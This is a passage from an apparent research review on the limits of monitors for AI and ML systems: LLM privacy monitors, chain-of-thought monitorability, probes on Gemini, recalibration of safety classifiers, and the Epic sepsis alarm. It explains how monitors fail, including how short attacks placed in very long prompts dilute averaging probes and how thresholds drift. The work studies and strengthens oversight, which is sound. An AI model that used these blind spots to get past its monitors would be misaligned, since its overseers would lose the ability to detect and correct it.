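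Xu raises TV by making some leaks visible. With probability λ, the leaked value comes from another field's pool, so the assistant might give a blood group as a delivery address. Because no value belongs to two pools, a value from the wrong pool occurs in a share λ of leaks and never in a normal session, so TV equals λ. At λ = 0.5, the best monitor catches half the leaks with no false alarms and has a balanced accuracy of 75%. A 20-line program that blocks any value from outside the requested field's pool matched the best possible result at every level of λ.

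### Nine language models against the bound

Nine language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, then acted as the monitor. At TV = 0, where no monitor can beat chance, they all scored at chance. At TV = 1, where the short program scored 100%, they averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. More capable models did no better than weaker ones, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, so newer models may do better.

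The original prompt only told the model it was the privacy monitor and asked whether the session was safe to release. Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, and to block it if not. Seven of the models ran with both prompts.

| TV | Best possible | Original prompt | Prompt that names the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.3% | 49.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 58.9% | 83.8% |

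The added instruction removed 61% of the shortfall at TV = 1 but made no meaningful difference at TV = 0. The second result is reassuring because an improvement at TV = 0 would have meant that the two classes differed in some unplanned way.

Xu concludes that the shortfall is mostly not due to a lack of capability. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the models could often recognise a mismatch once they knew it mattered. With the original prompt, a model might have noticed the blood group but taken it for an ordinary mistake rather than a leak. The remaining 16.2 points are still unexplained and could reflect a lack of capability or another missing instruction.

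The models also returned only a verdict, approve or block, and several of the larger ones gave the same verdict almost every time. Such a model scores about 50% even if it would rate most leaks as more suspicious than most normal sessions. If the models had returned suspicion scores, the experiment could have shown whether the poor results came from the ranking or the threshold.

### Three parts of a shortfall

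Xu divides the distance between a monitor and perfect balanced accuracy into three parts. Let H be the set of monitors that someone with a given amount of background knowledge could build, and let TV_H be the largest detection advantage of any monitor in H. For a monitor in H with balanced accuracy B,

1 − B = (1 − TV)/2 + (TV − TV_H)/2 + ((1 + TV_H)/2 − B).

The irreducible part, (1 − TV)/2, is the minimum loss for any monitor with this view. The knowledge part, (TV − TV_H)/2, is the extra loss for a monitor that lacks some fact about the data. The utilisation part is the remaining loss, which a better monitor with the same view and knowledge could avoid.

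To separate knowledge from utilisation, a control experiment takes the leaked value from the field's own pool, but at TV = 1 it is always one particular value that never appears in normal sessions. Someone who knew these values could detect every leak, but general knowledge about addresses or blood groups doesn't help. The table gives the average for the nine models in the main experiment and the models' average in the control, with the three parts in percentage points.

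| Leaked value at TV = 1 | Models' average | Irreducible | Knowledge | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From another field's pool | 60.9% | 0 | 0 | 39.1 |
| One particular value from the same pool | 49.8% | 0 | 50 | about 0 |

The experiment measures the total shortfall below the bound, but how that shortfall divides between knowledge and utilisation depends on the choice of H. A developer with enough labelled leaks could learn the particular values in the control. For that developer, TV_H would be 1, and the 50 points would count as utilisation rather than knowledge.

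Other researchers divide the shortfall differently. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, study monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. They compare a real monitor with the best possible one for that view and prove that the gap in accuracy is at most

√(2(I + E)).

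Here I, the information gap, measures how badly the monitor predicts the answer from the reasoning, and E, the elicitation error, measures how badly it judges a given answer. Both are KL divergences. The bound is an upper limit on the accuracy gap and does not show how much each error reduces accuracy. If I and E are both 0.02, the accuracy gap could be anything up to 28 percentage points.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) studies classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure. Its list of causes includes statistical noise, which is missing from the three-part split. Xu's experiment used 80 leaks and 80 normal sessions, so a single language model's balanced accuracy has a 95% margin of error of up to about 8 points. Noise also explains why the nine models averaged 50.6% at TV = 0, slightly above the bound.

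### Adding a second run to the view

An operator can overcome the limit set by a TV of zero by giving the monitor more evidence. For example, the operator can rerun the same request with a different customer's data in the system. If the stated value changes, it must have depended on that data. Xu tested this method with and without an explicit rule for comparing the two values.

| Evidence for the monitor | No rule | With the rule |
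|---|---|---|
| One session | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The session and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The session and the user's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the models had to predict the second run themselves. Their predictions matched the real value only 1.2% of the time, mostly because they repeated the value they had just read. The second run raises TV, but the models did not use most of that gain without the rule.

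The benefit also depends on which property the monitor checks. In another test, the monitor had to decide whether an assistant's verdict on a claim merely followed the user's opinion. Monitors given a rule and a second run in which the user held the opposite opinion averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o mini, which scored in the high nineties on leaks, performed at chance on this test.

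Another experiment has an exact bound for any number of runs k. A leaking system states a value drawn at random from the pool of four on each run, while a normal system always states the user's value. The assistant also reworded its reply on each run. A leak looks normal only if all k runs state the same value, which has probability 4^(1 − k), so TV is 1 − 4^(1 − k).

| Balanced accuracy | Two runs | Four runs | Eight runs |
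|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 87.5% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Rule: compare only the stated values | 88.4% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Rule: block on any difference | 78.9% | 91.9% | 91.2% |

With a precise rule, the models came within about one point of the bound. The other rule would block nearly every session if a model followed it literally, because the wording always differs. Most models compared the values anyway, which kept their scores well above 50%.

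A monitor that compares only a single value can miss leaks elsewhere in the reply. In a test where leaks could appear in two places, this narrow comparison caught 99.7% of leaks in the requested field but only 1.4% of those in the other place. A broad comparison caught 90.4% of leaks in the other place but raised false alarms on 75.7% of normal sessions.

Xu derives a limit for this trade-off. Suppose a reply has m parts, a leak is equally likely to affect any one of them, and each part also differs harmlessly between runs with probability q. A rule picks some parts and blocks the reply if any of them differs. The best such rule beats chance by a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/(qm) as replies grow longer. With ten parts and q = 0.2, its balanced accuracy is 58%.

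This limit applies only to rules that act on a single difference. The likelihood ratio in this problem is K/(qm), where K is the number of parts that differ, so the best monitor counts differences. In the example, it blocks at three or more differences and reaches 62%. With 100 parts it reaches about 54%, compared with 51% for the best rule that acts on a single difference. Its advantage over chance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(qm). Long replies therefore still weaken this method, but less than Xu's formula suggests.

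### A biased benchmark that two judges passed

In an earlier version of the benchmark, Xu wrote one pair of values for each field by hand and did not assign the values at random. Two leading language models rated the two values in each of the 40 pairs as impossible to tell apart from a single session. A sign test then showed a bias. In 25 of the 28 pairs whose values had a natural order, the other customer's value was the larger, higher or later one. If both orders were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 3 times in 100,000. A monitor could therefore beat chance by blocking large values.

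Using one fixed pair of values per field was a more basic problem than the order of the values. Each value always belonged to the same class, so the total variation distance (TV) was formally 1. A language model can judge whether the values look equally plausible, but that affected only how easily a monitor could guess the classes. Random assignment makes TV provably zero, so no judge has to approve the values.

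Correcting the benchmark overturned three of Xu's own findings. For example, one model that had seemed stuck at 50% under every method reached 79%. For models given the user's true value but no comparison rule, accuracy fell from 90% to 68.2%, because they had partly relied on the size of the values.

Xu also repeated the main comparison on replies from real server software with a known flaw that delivers one customer's stored data to another. Models with one session scored 51.0%, and models with a second run and the rule scored 92.6%. The values in the replies still came from the constructed pools, so TV for one session was again zero by design. The experiment does not measure how often real leaks look out of place (λ), so it cannot give the TV of real traffic.

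### An estimated floor on the delay

When the data are not constructed, the experimenter has to estimate the bound. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studies how many tokens a language model produces between the start of a hallucination and the alarm. The test data were 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked unsupported passages, and 943 of the answers had at least one such passage.

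The detectors read 33 features of each token, such as the probability that the language model gave it. Itkin estimates the KL divergence between the features of hallucinated and faithful tokens at 3.5. With an average of 100 tokens between false alarms, the formula for the shortest possible delay gives (ln 100)/3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens. The table shows what trained detectors achieved at the same false-alarm setting. The recurrent network carries information forward from earlier tokens. CUSUM is the cumulative sum rule.

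| Detector | Share of onsets caught | Average delay when caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 31% | 30.8 tokens |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 40% | 17.9 tokens |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 30% | 13.4 tokens |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 tokens |

The fastest detector's average delay was about nine times the floor, excluding the 76% of onsets it missed. If each miss is counted as a delay until the end of the answer, the average delays are between 56 and 66 tokens, more than forty times the floor. The false-alarm setting was also lenient. It allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens, which is more than one per faithful answer, since a typical answer has about 120 tokens.

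Itkin divides the ninefold gap into two factors. The network's score gains 0.78 units of evidence per token instead of 3.5, which makes the expected delay 4.5 times as long, or 5.9 tokens. The second factor, about two, arises because scores for neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated, and the formula describes such scores poorly over short stretches. Rescaling the score cannot change the first factor. Adding features that raised the estimated divergence by 0.83 did not speed up detection.

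The features may partly explain this. The difference between their averages for hallucinated and faithful tokens accounts for only 0.40 of the 3.5 units. Most of the rest comes from how widely the features vary, which the trained scores seem to capture poorly.

Itkin calls the assumptions behind the floor idealised. The calculation treats tokens as independent once it is known whether they are hallucinated, although several features depend on neighbouring tokens. It also assumes that each feature follows a bell curve and is independent of the others. A method that does not assume bell curves gives a divergence of 2.8 and a floor of 1.6 tokens. The figures come from one collection of answers and cover only the first hallucination in each answer.

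Itkin argues that the true floor is probably higher than 1.3 because correlated tokens carry less information. A higher floor would be closer to what the detectors achieved, so the true gap would be smaller than the reported one, whereas Itkin infers that it is at least as large. The formula also assumes that the change lasts until the alarm, but the marked passages average only about 11 tokens, so many hallucinations are over before even the fastest detector reacts. The experiment shows that these detectors are slow and miss most onsets, but the floor is too uncertain to determine how much of that is due to the detectors themselves.

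### Changing what the checks record

In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) start from the rule that a monitor's detection advantage cannot exceed the TV of the evidence it receives. They then change that evidence while keeping the monitored program fixed, but they neither construct nor estimate TV.

AI agents wrote programs for five tasks, along with checks meant to raise an alarm if something a program relied on stopped being true. The programs then ran without the agents. The experimenters changed the environment and counted a program as failed if its score fell below half of the original.

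In the arcade game Seaquest, for example, a program steers a submarine to rescue divers. One of its checks tested whether the number of divers on board rose by one when the submarine reached a diver. When the experimenters made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never produced a result. No alarm went off, even though the program rescued nobody.

When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the programs, the checks missed 52% of failures in Seaquest and 55% in Kangaroo, both arcade games, and 64% in a task where the program adjusts the number of servers for an online service. They missed 89% in AppWorld, where the program compiles a daily report from several apps. In a survival game, they caught all eight failures.

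To find out why, Cao and colleagues added more relations for the checks to examine. Each relation is one statistic of one recorded variable. Informative relations had raised alarms for other programs under the same change, while unrelated relations had almost never done so. The table gives the share of failures missed. The row for servers includes programs by seven models.

| Task | Original checks | Plus unrelated relations | Plus as many informative relations | Plus 32 random relations |
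|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 52% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| Servers | 65% | 63% | 4% | 4% |
| Kangaroo | 48% | 48% | 20% | 15% |

The original checks and the two matched sets of relations had false-alarm rates within about two percentage points of each other on unchanged runs. The program and the number of added relations were the same for both matched sets, so the difference between the sets comes from what the relations record. Unlike choosing random relations, choosing informative ones requires knowing the change in advance.

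However, the alarm rule was part of the problem. The standard rule raises an alarm when events contradict a check at least three times and more often than they confirm it. In Seaquest, Cao and colleagues instead compared the number of contradictions with the range in 20 normal runs, but this still missed 61% of failures. When they also compared the number of confirmations, misses fell to 15%, with false alarms on 4% of unchanged runs. In the example with the divers, the confirmations drop to zero.

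The original checks already produced these counts, so a better rule could have used them without new relations if it also had the normal runs for comparison. The settings were chosen on the same data, which makes the result look better than it should. The same rule missed 11% to 20% of failures on other Codex programs and 48% on server programs written by six other models.

Clearer instructions also helped Codex. When the prompt explained that only an alarm would call the agent back, misses by new programs fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. All 16 new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening, and without such checks they would have missed 70%. Three open-weight models given the same explanation in AppWorld still missed between 84% and 100%.

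A monitor's measured performance also depends on which cases count as normal. The next table uses Seaquest runs in which the environment changed but the program kept working.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detection advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's own checks | 48% | 23% | 0.25 |
| General monitor | 95% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Outcome rule | 93% | 11% | 0.82 |

The general monitor learns the usual ranges of many statistics from 20 normal runs. Its false-alarm rate on unchanged runs is 3%, but it flags harmless changes almost as often as harmful ones. It is hardly better than the program's own checks at telling the two apart. The experiment with added relations also counted false alarms on unchanged runs, so it shows that changes can be detected from the records but doesn't show whether harmful changes can be distinguished from harmless ones.

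The outcome rule raises an alarm when the number of rescues falls below half its usual level. It does well partly because failure is defined in a very similar way. Apart from sampling error, its advantage of 0.82 shows that the total variation distance (TV) between failures and harmless changes is at least about 0.82 for a view that includes the rescues. AppWorld programs have no such signal because they cannot observe whether their report is correct.

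These results depend on the changes that the experimenters chose. In Seaquest, 5 of the 25 changes caused 187 of the 295 failures, so a different selection could give very different miss rates. To estimate the TV of real traffic, an operator needs labelled failures from the deployed system, and even then a monitor's measured advantage gives only a lower limit on the TV.

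## Experiments that change the data after a monitor is calibrated

After setting a monitor's threshold, an experimenter can change the data and measure the error rates again. If the error rates rise, the scores may have shifted relative to the threshold while still ranking failures above normal cases, or the ranking may have become less accurate. A new threshold can correct for the shift but can't improve the ranking.

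One pair of error rates can help show whether a change in the data has made the monitor's ranking worse. An ROC curve never falls from left to right, so a curve through a false-alarm rate F and a detection rate D has an AUROC of at least D(1 − F) and at most 1 − F(1 − D). If the false-alarm rate and the miss rate both rise after the change, the new point lies below the old curve, so the ranking must have got worse.

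### Longer prompts and conversations

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their Gemini probes on short inputs. They set the thresholds on other short prompts, without a fixed target for the false-alarm rate. They tested the probes on coding requests and attacks they had surrounded with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | How it combines token scores | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Misses, short | Misses, long | Lowest possible AUROC, long |
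|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | weighted average | 0.3% | 0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.12 |
| MultiMax | highest score | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.92 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | sum of 20 highest scores, one per head | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0% | 0.18 |
| Rolling attention | highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.96 |

The simple probe that missed almost every attack in long prompts averages its scores over all tokens. A 500-token request makes up less than 0.1% of such a prompt, so it hardly changes the average. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight but has a similar weakness. In the results of Kramár and colleagues, it missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts and raised no false alarms, although they write that it raises too many false alarms on such prompts.

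MultiMax avoids dilution by taking the highest score. But each additional harmless token adds another chance of a high score, so false alarms become more common, as they do when a monitor checks the same run repeatedly. Its AUROC on long prompts was at least 0.92, so its ranking largely held up but the threshold no longer worked. For the attention probe and the 20-head version, the error rates are consistent with any ranking from very poor to perfect. The exact rates also depend on chance, since MultiMax versions varied widely between training runs.

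The rolling attention probe missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, although the training data included 41 such conversations. It missed 8.58% of attacks in short single prompts. False alarms on harmless security questions were also higher for conversations, at 11.48% compared with 6.71%. The increase in both error rates suggests that the probe is worse at ranking attacks above harmless questions in conversations. However, the false-alarm rates for conversations move in steps of 1.64 points, which implies a test set of only about 61 harmless conversations, so the increase in false alarms could be due to chance.

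Training an attention probe directly on long prompts reduced its miss rate on such prompts to 1.34%, with false alarms on 1.17% of harmless ones, but training was 22 times as expensive. The rolling attention probe did nearly as well after training only on short inputs.

### New kinds of harmless prompt

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) studies an alarm that monitors the stream of scores from a safety classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model. The alarm goes off when the distribution of the latest scores differs too much from that of a reference sample, as measured by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

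The false-alarm rate was 4.3% on harmless prompts like those used for calibration, and 23.4% on a mix that also contained assistant chats, code, creative writing and longer conversations. Leong then set a new threshold on a sample of the mix, which lowered the rate to 2.6%. The mix contained no harmful prompts, so this test could not measure how many real changes the new threshold would miss.

The classifier itself did worse than the alarm. It scored 62% of the creative-writing prompts above 0.5, its cut-off for unsafe content. Leong removed all prompts that scored above 0.5 before testing the alarm, so neither 23.4% nor 2.6% applies to the full mix.

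### Recalibration step by step

The simplest way to recalibrate is to take a fresh sample of normal cases and set the threshold so that a share α of them score above it. An operator who learns the outcome of each case can instead adjust the threshold continuously. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. During each attempt at a task, the monitor uses the model's internal features to predict whether the attempt will fail, and raises an alarm if so. The target is a false alarm on 10% of successful attempts.

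1. Before deployment, set a first threshold using successful attempts.
2. During each attempt, keep the threshold fixed and record the highest risk score, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. If the attempt succeeded despite an alarm, raise the threshold by 0.045.
4. If it succeeded without an alarm, lower the threshold by 0.005.
5. If it failed, leave the threshold alone.

Each false alarm moves the threshold by η(1 − α), and each success without an alarm moves it by ηα in the opposite direction. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the first step is nine times the second, so the steps cancel out when one success in ten sets off an alarm.

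The long-run guarantee holds without any assumption about the data. After N successes, the threshold has moved by η times the difference between the number of false alarms and αN. A threshold above 1 produces no alarms, so it falls, and one below 0 always produces alarms, so it rises. The total movement is therefore at most 1 + η, and the false-alarm rate is within (1 + η)/(ηN) of α. With these settings, this bound is 21/N, or about two percentage points after 1,000 successes.

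The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor with random scores would also settle at a 10% false-alarm rate, and it would catch 10% of failures.

Jadhav and colleagues tested the rule on simulated robots. Every 60 attempts, they changed the conditions without any signal to the monitor, for example by dimming the light, recolouring objects, moving the camera or wearing down the gripper. The false-alarm rate was between 0.082 and 0.089 across the sets of tasks. The rate for SAFE, an earlier monitor with a fixed threshold, was between 0.082 and 0.232. SAFE also computes its scores differently, so the threshold rule may not explain the whole difference.

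When the light and the objects changed together, the false-alarm rate rose to between 0.19 and 0.37. The robots failed in 45% to 78% of these attempts, which left few successes to learn from. At a failure rate of 78%, a block of 60 attempts contains about 13 successes, so the guarantee of 21/N is above 1 and does not limit the false-alarm rate. Raising the threshold by 0.2 requires at least five false alarms, which is 38% of those successes.

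### Why the threshold must ignore failures

Jadhav and colleagues also tried updating the threshold after every attempt, whether or not it succeeded. The rule then holds the flag rate at 10%. Correct alarms count towards that rate, so each failure the monitor catches raises the threshold just as a false alarm would.

| Threshold moves after | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 0.082 | 0.941 |
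| Every attempt | 0.005 | 0.294 |

If a monitor flags 10% of attempts and a share π of attempts fail, it can catch at most 0.1/π of the failures. The rates in the bottom row imply that about a third of attempts failed, since 0.33 × 0.294 + 0.67 × 0.005 ≈ 0.10. Even a perfect monitor could have caught only about 30% of the failures at that flag rate, so the threshold rule caused almost all of the drop in detection.

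An operator who adjusts a threshold to keep the number of alerts constant makes the same mistake. If failures become more common, the threshold rises and the monitor misses more of them.

### What a new threshold cannot restore

Recalibration moves a monitor along its current ROC curve. Suppose scores for normal cases follow a bell curve centred at 0 and scores for failures follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The operator sets the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, and then the scores change.

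| Change | False alarms at old threshold | Detection at old threshold | Detection after a return to 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 64% | 64% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 26% | 91% | 64% |
| Only normal scores rise by 1 | 26% | 64% | 26% |

The false-alarm rate rises equally in both cases, and recalibration brings it back to 5% in both. But if only the normal scores have risen, the monitor then catches 26% of failures instead of 64%. An operator who checks only false alarms would miss this drop. If this score is the only information available to the monitor, retraining cannot help, because a higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio and the monitor's curve is therefore already the envelope.

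After the data change, a monitor may also perform below the achievable limit even when that limit is still high. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms and switched the task or the model version without warning. An unchanged monitor had an average AUROC of 0.62 on the task it had learned and 0.536 after a switch. If its scores for failed and successful runs followed bell curves of equal width, then after a switch it would catch only about 12% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate, however carefully the operator set the threshold.

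The monitor also refits the last layer of its network after each run, using the outcome. This changes the ranking, which a new threshold cannot do. After a switch, its AUROC averaged 0.656. It did no better than the unchanged monitor in the first ten runs, but by runs 21 to 30 its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the unchanged monitor. The features therefore still contained information about failures that the old ranking did not use. Before the switch, when the data had not yet changed, the AUROC was lower with refitting (0.56) than without it (0.62).

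These runs tested only the ranking. A 10% threshold needs at least nine successful calibration runs, and each test had five calibration runs in total.

At similar false-alarm rates of about 10% in the simulations, the refitted monitor caught 80% to 97% of failures by the end of the attempt, and the unchanged one caught 39% to 90%. These figures cover attempts from the 21st onward after each change. Much of the difference may come from elapsed time, which the refitted layer weights directly and the unchanged one does not. Failed attempts always ran to the time limit, and on one set of tasks an alarm based only on elapsed time could catch every failure with false alarms on 10.1% of successes.

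A fairer test counts only alarms raised before the shortest successful attempt at the same task would have ended. On the main set of tasks, the refitted monitor had caught 48% of failures by that point and raised false alarms on 7.3% of successes. The unchanged monitor had caught 39% of failures and raised false alarms on 9.0% of successes. The AUROC, which also excludes late scores, rose by only 0.02 to 0.05 on four of the five test sets and not at all on the fifth.

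Leong tried to adapt safety classifiers without new labels. An added layer returns a set of possible labels for each prompt ("safe", "unsafe" or both) and is meant to include the right one 90% of the time. For Llama Guard 3, the sets included the right label for 89% of harmless prompts before the data changed, but for only 17.5% of rephrased harmful prompts afterwards. Reweighting the old cases to resemble the new ones raised the lower figure by 1.5 percentage points. Llama Guard represents each prompt with 4,096 numbers, which is enough to separate a few hundred old and new prompts perfectly. As a result, every old case received the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had almost no effect.

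Compressing the 4,096 numbers to 32 before reweighting raised the share of sets that included the right label from 55.5% to 88.5% on a collection of jailbreaks. This gain is less impressive than it looks because a set with both labels always includes the right one, and Leong did not measure how often the sets contained both. All the old cases were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the old cases contained no information about how the classifier scores harmful prompts.

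### When there is no healthy reference period

Recalibrating a monitor requires normal cases to set the threshold, and a deployed model may not provide any. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three language models keep track of budgets, stock and similar records in conversations of 100 turns, with one question per turn. Their accuracy fell from about 0.6 over the first five turns to about 0.1 beyond turn 20. Accuracy also collapsed when the questions stayed easy. When the models received a correct summary of the current records instead of the whole conversation, accuracy on the easy questions stayed between 0.82 and 0.86.

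The alarms in this study are designed to detect a decline over a whole conversation. Şenol calibrated them on conversations of constant difficulty, meant to represent normal operation, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of them. But accuracy collapsed in those conversations too, and in most configurations no threshold could keep alarms on accuracy within the target. Alarms on other measures caught at most 11% of planned changes in difficulty within 33 turns. The design also prevented any alarm before turn 40. By then, the collapse was over and the first planned change, at turn 34, had happened.

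Collecting more conversations of this kind would not help, because they would only confirm that a collapse is normal. The reference has to come from somewhere else. Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy that a single test on n checked answers can detect 80% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate:

smallest drop = (1.64σ₀ + 0.84σ₁)/√n,

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer's correctness before and after the drop. If an operator knew from another source that accuracy should be 0.6, 20 checked answers would be enough to detect a fall of 0.27. The actual fall was about 0.5.

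A good reference may not be enough for a monitor that has no checked answers. In another experiment, Şenol replayed completed sessions of short maths problems as a stream. Sessions in the first part left out the model's own earlier replies, and those in the second part kept them. Keeping the replies lowered the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, from 90% to 69%, so the first part of the stream was healthy. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the best alarm caught 6.7% of the switches from the first part to the second, barely more than the 5% that random alarms would catch.

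One of the signals, stability, partly explains this result. Stability measures how similar a model's repeated replies to the same prompt are. It rose after the switch, so an alarm set off by falling stability could not detect the problem. The same happened in the long conversations, where GPT-4o-mini's stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, because the model gave similar wrong answers each time.

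Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments because harmless traffic changes over time. However, if the model or monitor slowly gets worse, the rolling reference will come to include the worse results, which will then count as normal. An operator can guard against this by regularly testing the system on a fixed set of cases with known answers, though a fixed set will not reveal problems with new kinds of input.

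### What imposed changes reveal about natural ones

Experimenters who impose a change know the point at which it starts and can compare the results with a run in which nothing changed. Such an experiment can prove that a monitor fails in a particular way, but not how often it will do so in use. The result depends on the size of the change, which the experimenter chose. For example, Jadhav and colleagues adjusted most of their single changes so that the robots would fail in about 40% of attempts. Milder changes would have left more successful attempts to use in correcting the threshold.

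An imposed change can also include more than the experimenter intended. In Leong's main experiment, each of 800 runs had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five collections of altered prompts. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm went off only after the change and stayed silent in a matching run without the change. But most of the altered prompts were harmful, so the alarm may have responded to the increase in harmful prompts rather than to their new form.

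One collection hid harmful passages in long harmless texts, but the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left two thirds of them with no harmful passage. The alarm still went off. In a reviewed sample from another collection, 14% to 20% of the supposedly rephrased prompts were refusals from the model asked to rephrase them.

Most of these changes were also sudden. When Leong introduced rephrased prompts gradually, the average delay before the alarm rose from 94 prompts for a 50-prompt transition to 210 for a 200-prompt transition. Natural changes may take weeks, and a delay measured after a sudden change is of little use for estimating how long a monitor would take to detect them.

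The reason a monitor fails in an experiment is more likely to carry over to real traffic than the measured failure rate. A short attack in a very long prompt will have little effect on an averaging probe's score, whether the prompt is natural or constructed. But Kramár and colleagues placed each attack in a single position, either at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A real attacker might spread harmful content throughout the prompt, and the averaging probe could then miss far fewer attacks than it did in the experiment.

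## What records of deployed systems show

Records of live use contain real failures, which experimenters can only imitate, but seldom show how many failures a monitor missed. Staff usually check only the cases that set off an alarm, so failures the monitor misses usually stay in the record as normal cases.

### Auditing the cases without an alarm

Suppose a model handles 1,000,000 interactions, of which 1,000 are failures. A monitor flags 5,000 interactions, and reviewers find 600 failures among them, so precision is 12%. Because failures are rare, the operator can also estimate the false-alarm rate by dividing the 4,400 false alarms by all 1,000,000 interactions, which gives about 0.44%. The detection rate is 60%, but the operator cannot calculate it without knowing that the 995,000 unflagged interactions contain 400 failures.

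A random audit of 2,000 unflagged interactions would find 0.8 of those misses on average. Each audited interaction represents about 498 unflagged ones, so each miss found adds about 498 to the estimated total.

| Misses found in 2,000 audits | Chance of this result | Estimated total misses | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 36% | 498 | 55% |
| 2 | 14% | 995 | 38% |
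| 3 or more | 5% | 1,493 or more | 29% or less |

By the 3/n rule, an audit that finds no misses is still consistent with as many as about 1,500, so the detection rate could be as low as 29%. The operator has to audit about 50,000 interactions to find 20 misses on average. Even if that audit finds exactly 20, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 49% to 71%.

The operator also has to weight the audited cases. Adding one audited miss to the 600 caught failures without weighting it would give a detection rate of 600/601, or 99.8%. Medical statisticians call this error verification bias. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes how it arises in diagnostic testing, where the test result can determine which patients get a confirmatory biopsy.

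Auditing the highest-scoring unflagged cases finds more misses for the same effort. Suppose half of the 400 misses are among the 20,000 interactions just below the threshold. An audit of 2,000 of these would find about 20. The other 200 misses are among the remaining 975,000 interactions, and an audit of 2,000 of those would probably find none, so the misses with the lowest scores are the hardest to count.

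Failures discovered independently of the monitor can also be used to estimate its detection rate. If users report 50 failures and the monitor had flagged 30 of them, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. This works only if users are as likely to report a flagged failure as a missed one. That condition fails when the monitor blocks the replies it flags, because users never see those failures.

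Estimating an upper limit on how many failures a monitor could be missing takes much more work than measuring its flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues reported a flag rate of 0.05% for Anthropic's production traffic. If Anthropic audited 30,000 random unflagged exchanges and found no failures, it could claim with 95% confidence that at most one in 10,000 unflagged exchanges was a failure. The monitor would flag about 500 of every million exchanges. If only one flag in ten were correct, it would catch 50 failures and might still miss 100.

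### The Epic sepsis alarm

Hospital records allow a fuller count because they contain test results and treatments for patients with and without an alarm. One widely used alarm system predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released the first version in 2018. The alarm system recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes.

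*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested this version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 6.6%. In the table, a score of 6 or more counts as an alarm. The table also shows the result expected from random alarms at the same rate.

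| | Sepsis alarm | Random alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stays flagged | 6,971 (18%) | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases caught | 843 | 463 |
| Detection rate | 33% | 18% |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 18% |
| Precision | 12% | 6.6% |
| Detection advantage | 0.16 | 0 |

The alarm caught 380 more sepsis cases than random alarms would have, but it missed two thirds of all cases. Of the 843 patients it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. The alarm was less useful for the other 660, who had.

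Wong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases by billing codes and dated their onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients who clinicians already suspect have sepsis. Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores produced after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants a warning before its clinicians notice the problem.

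### Validations of the second version

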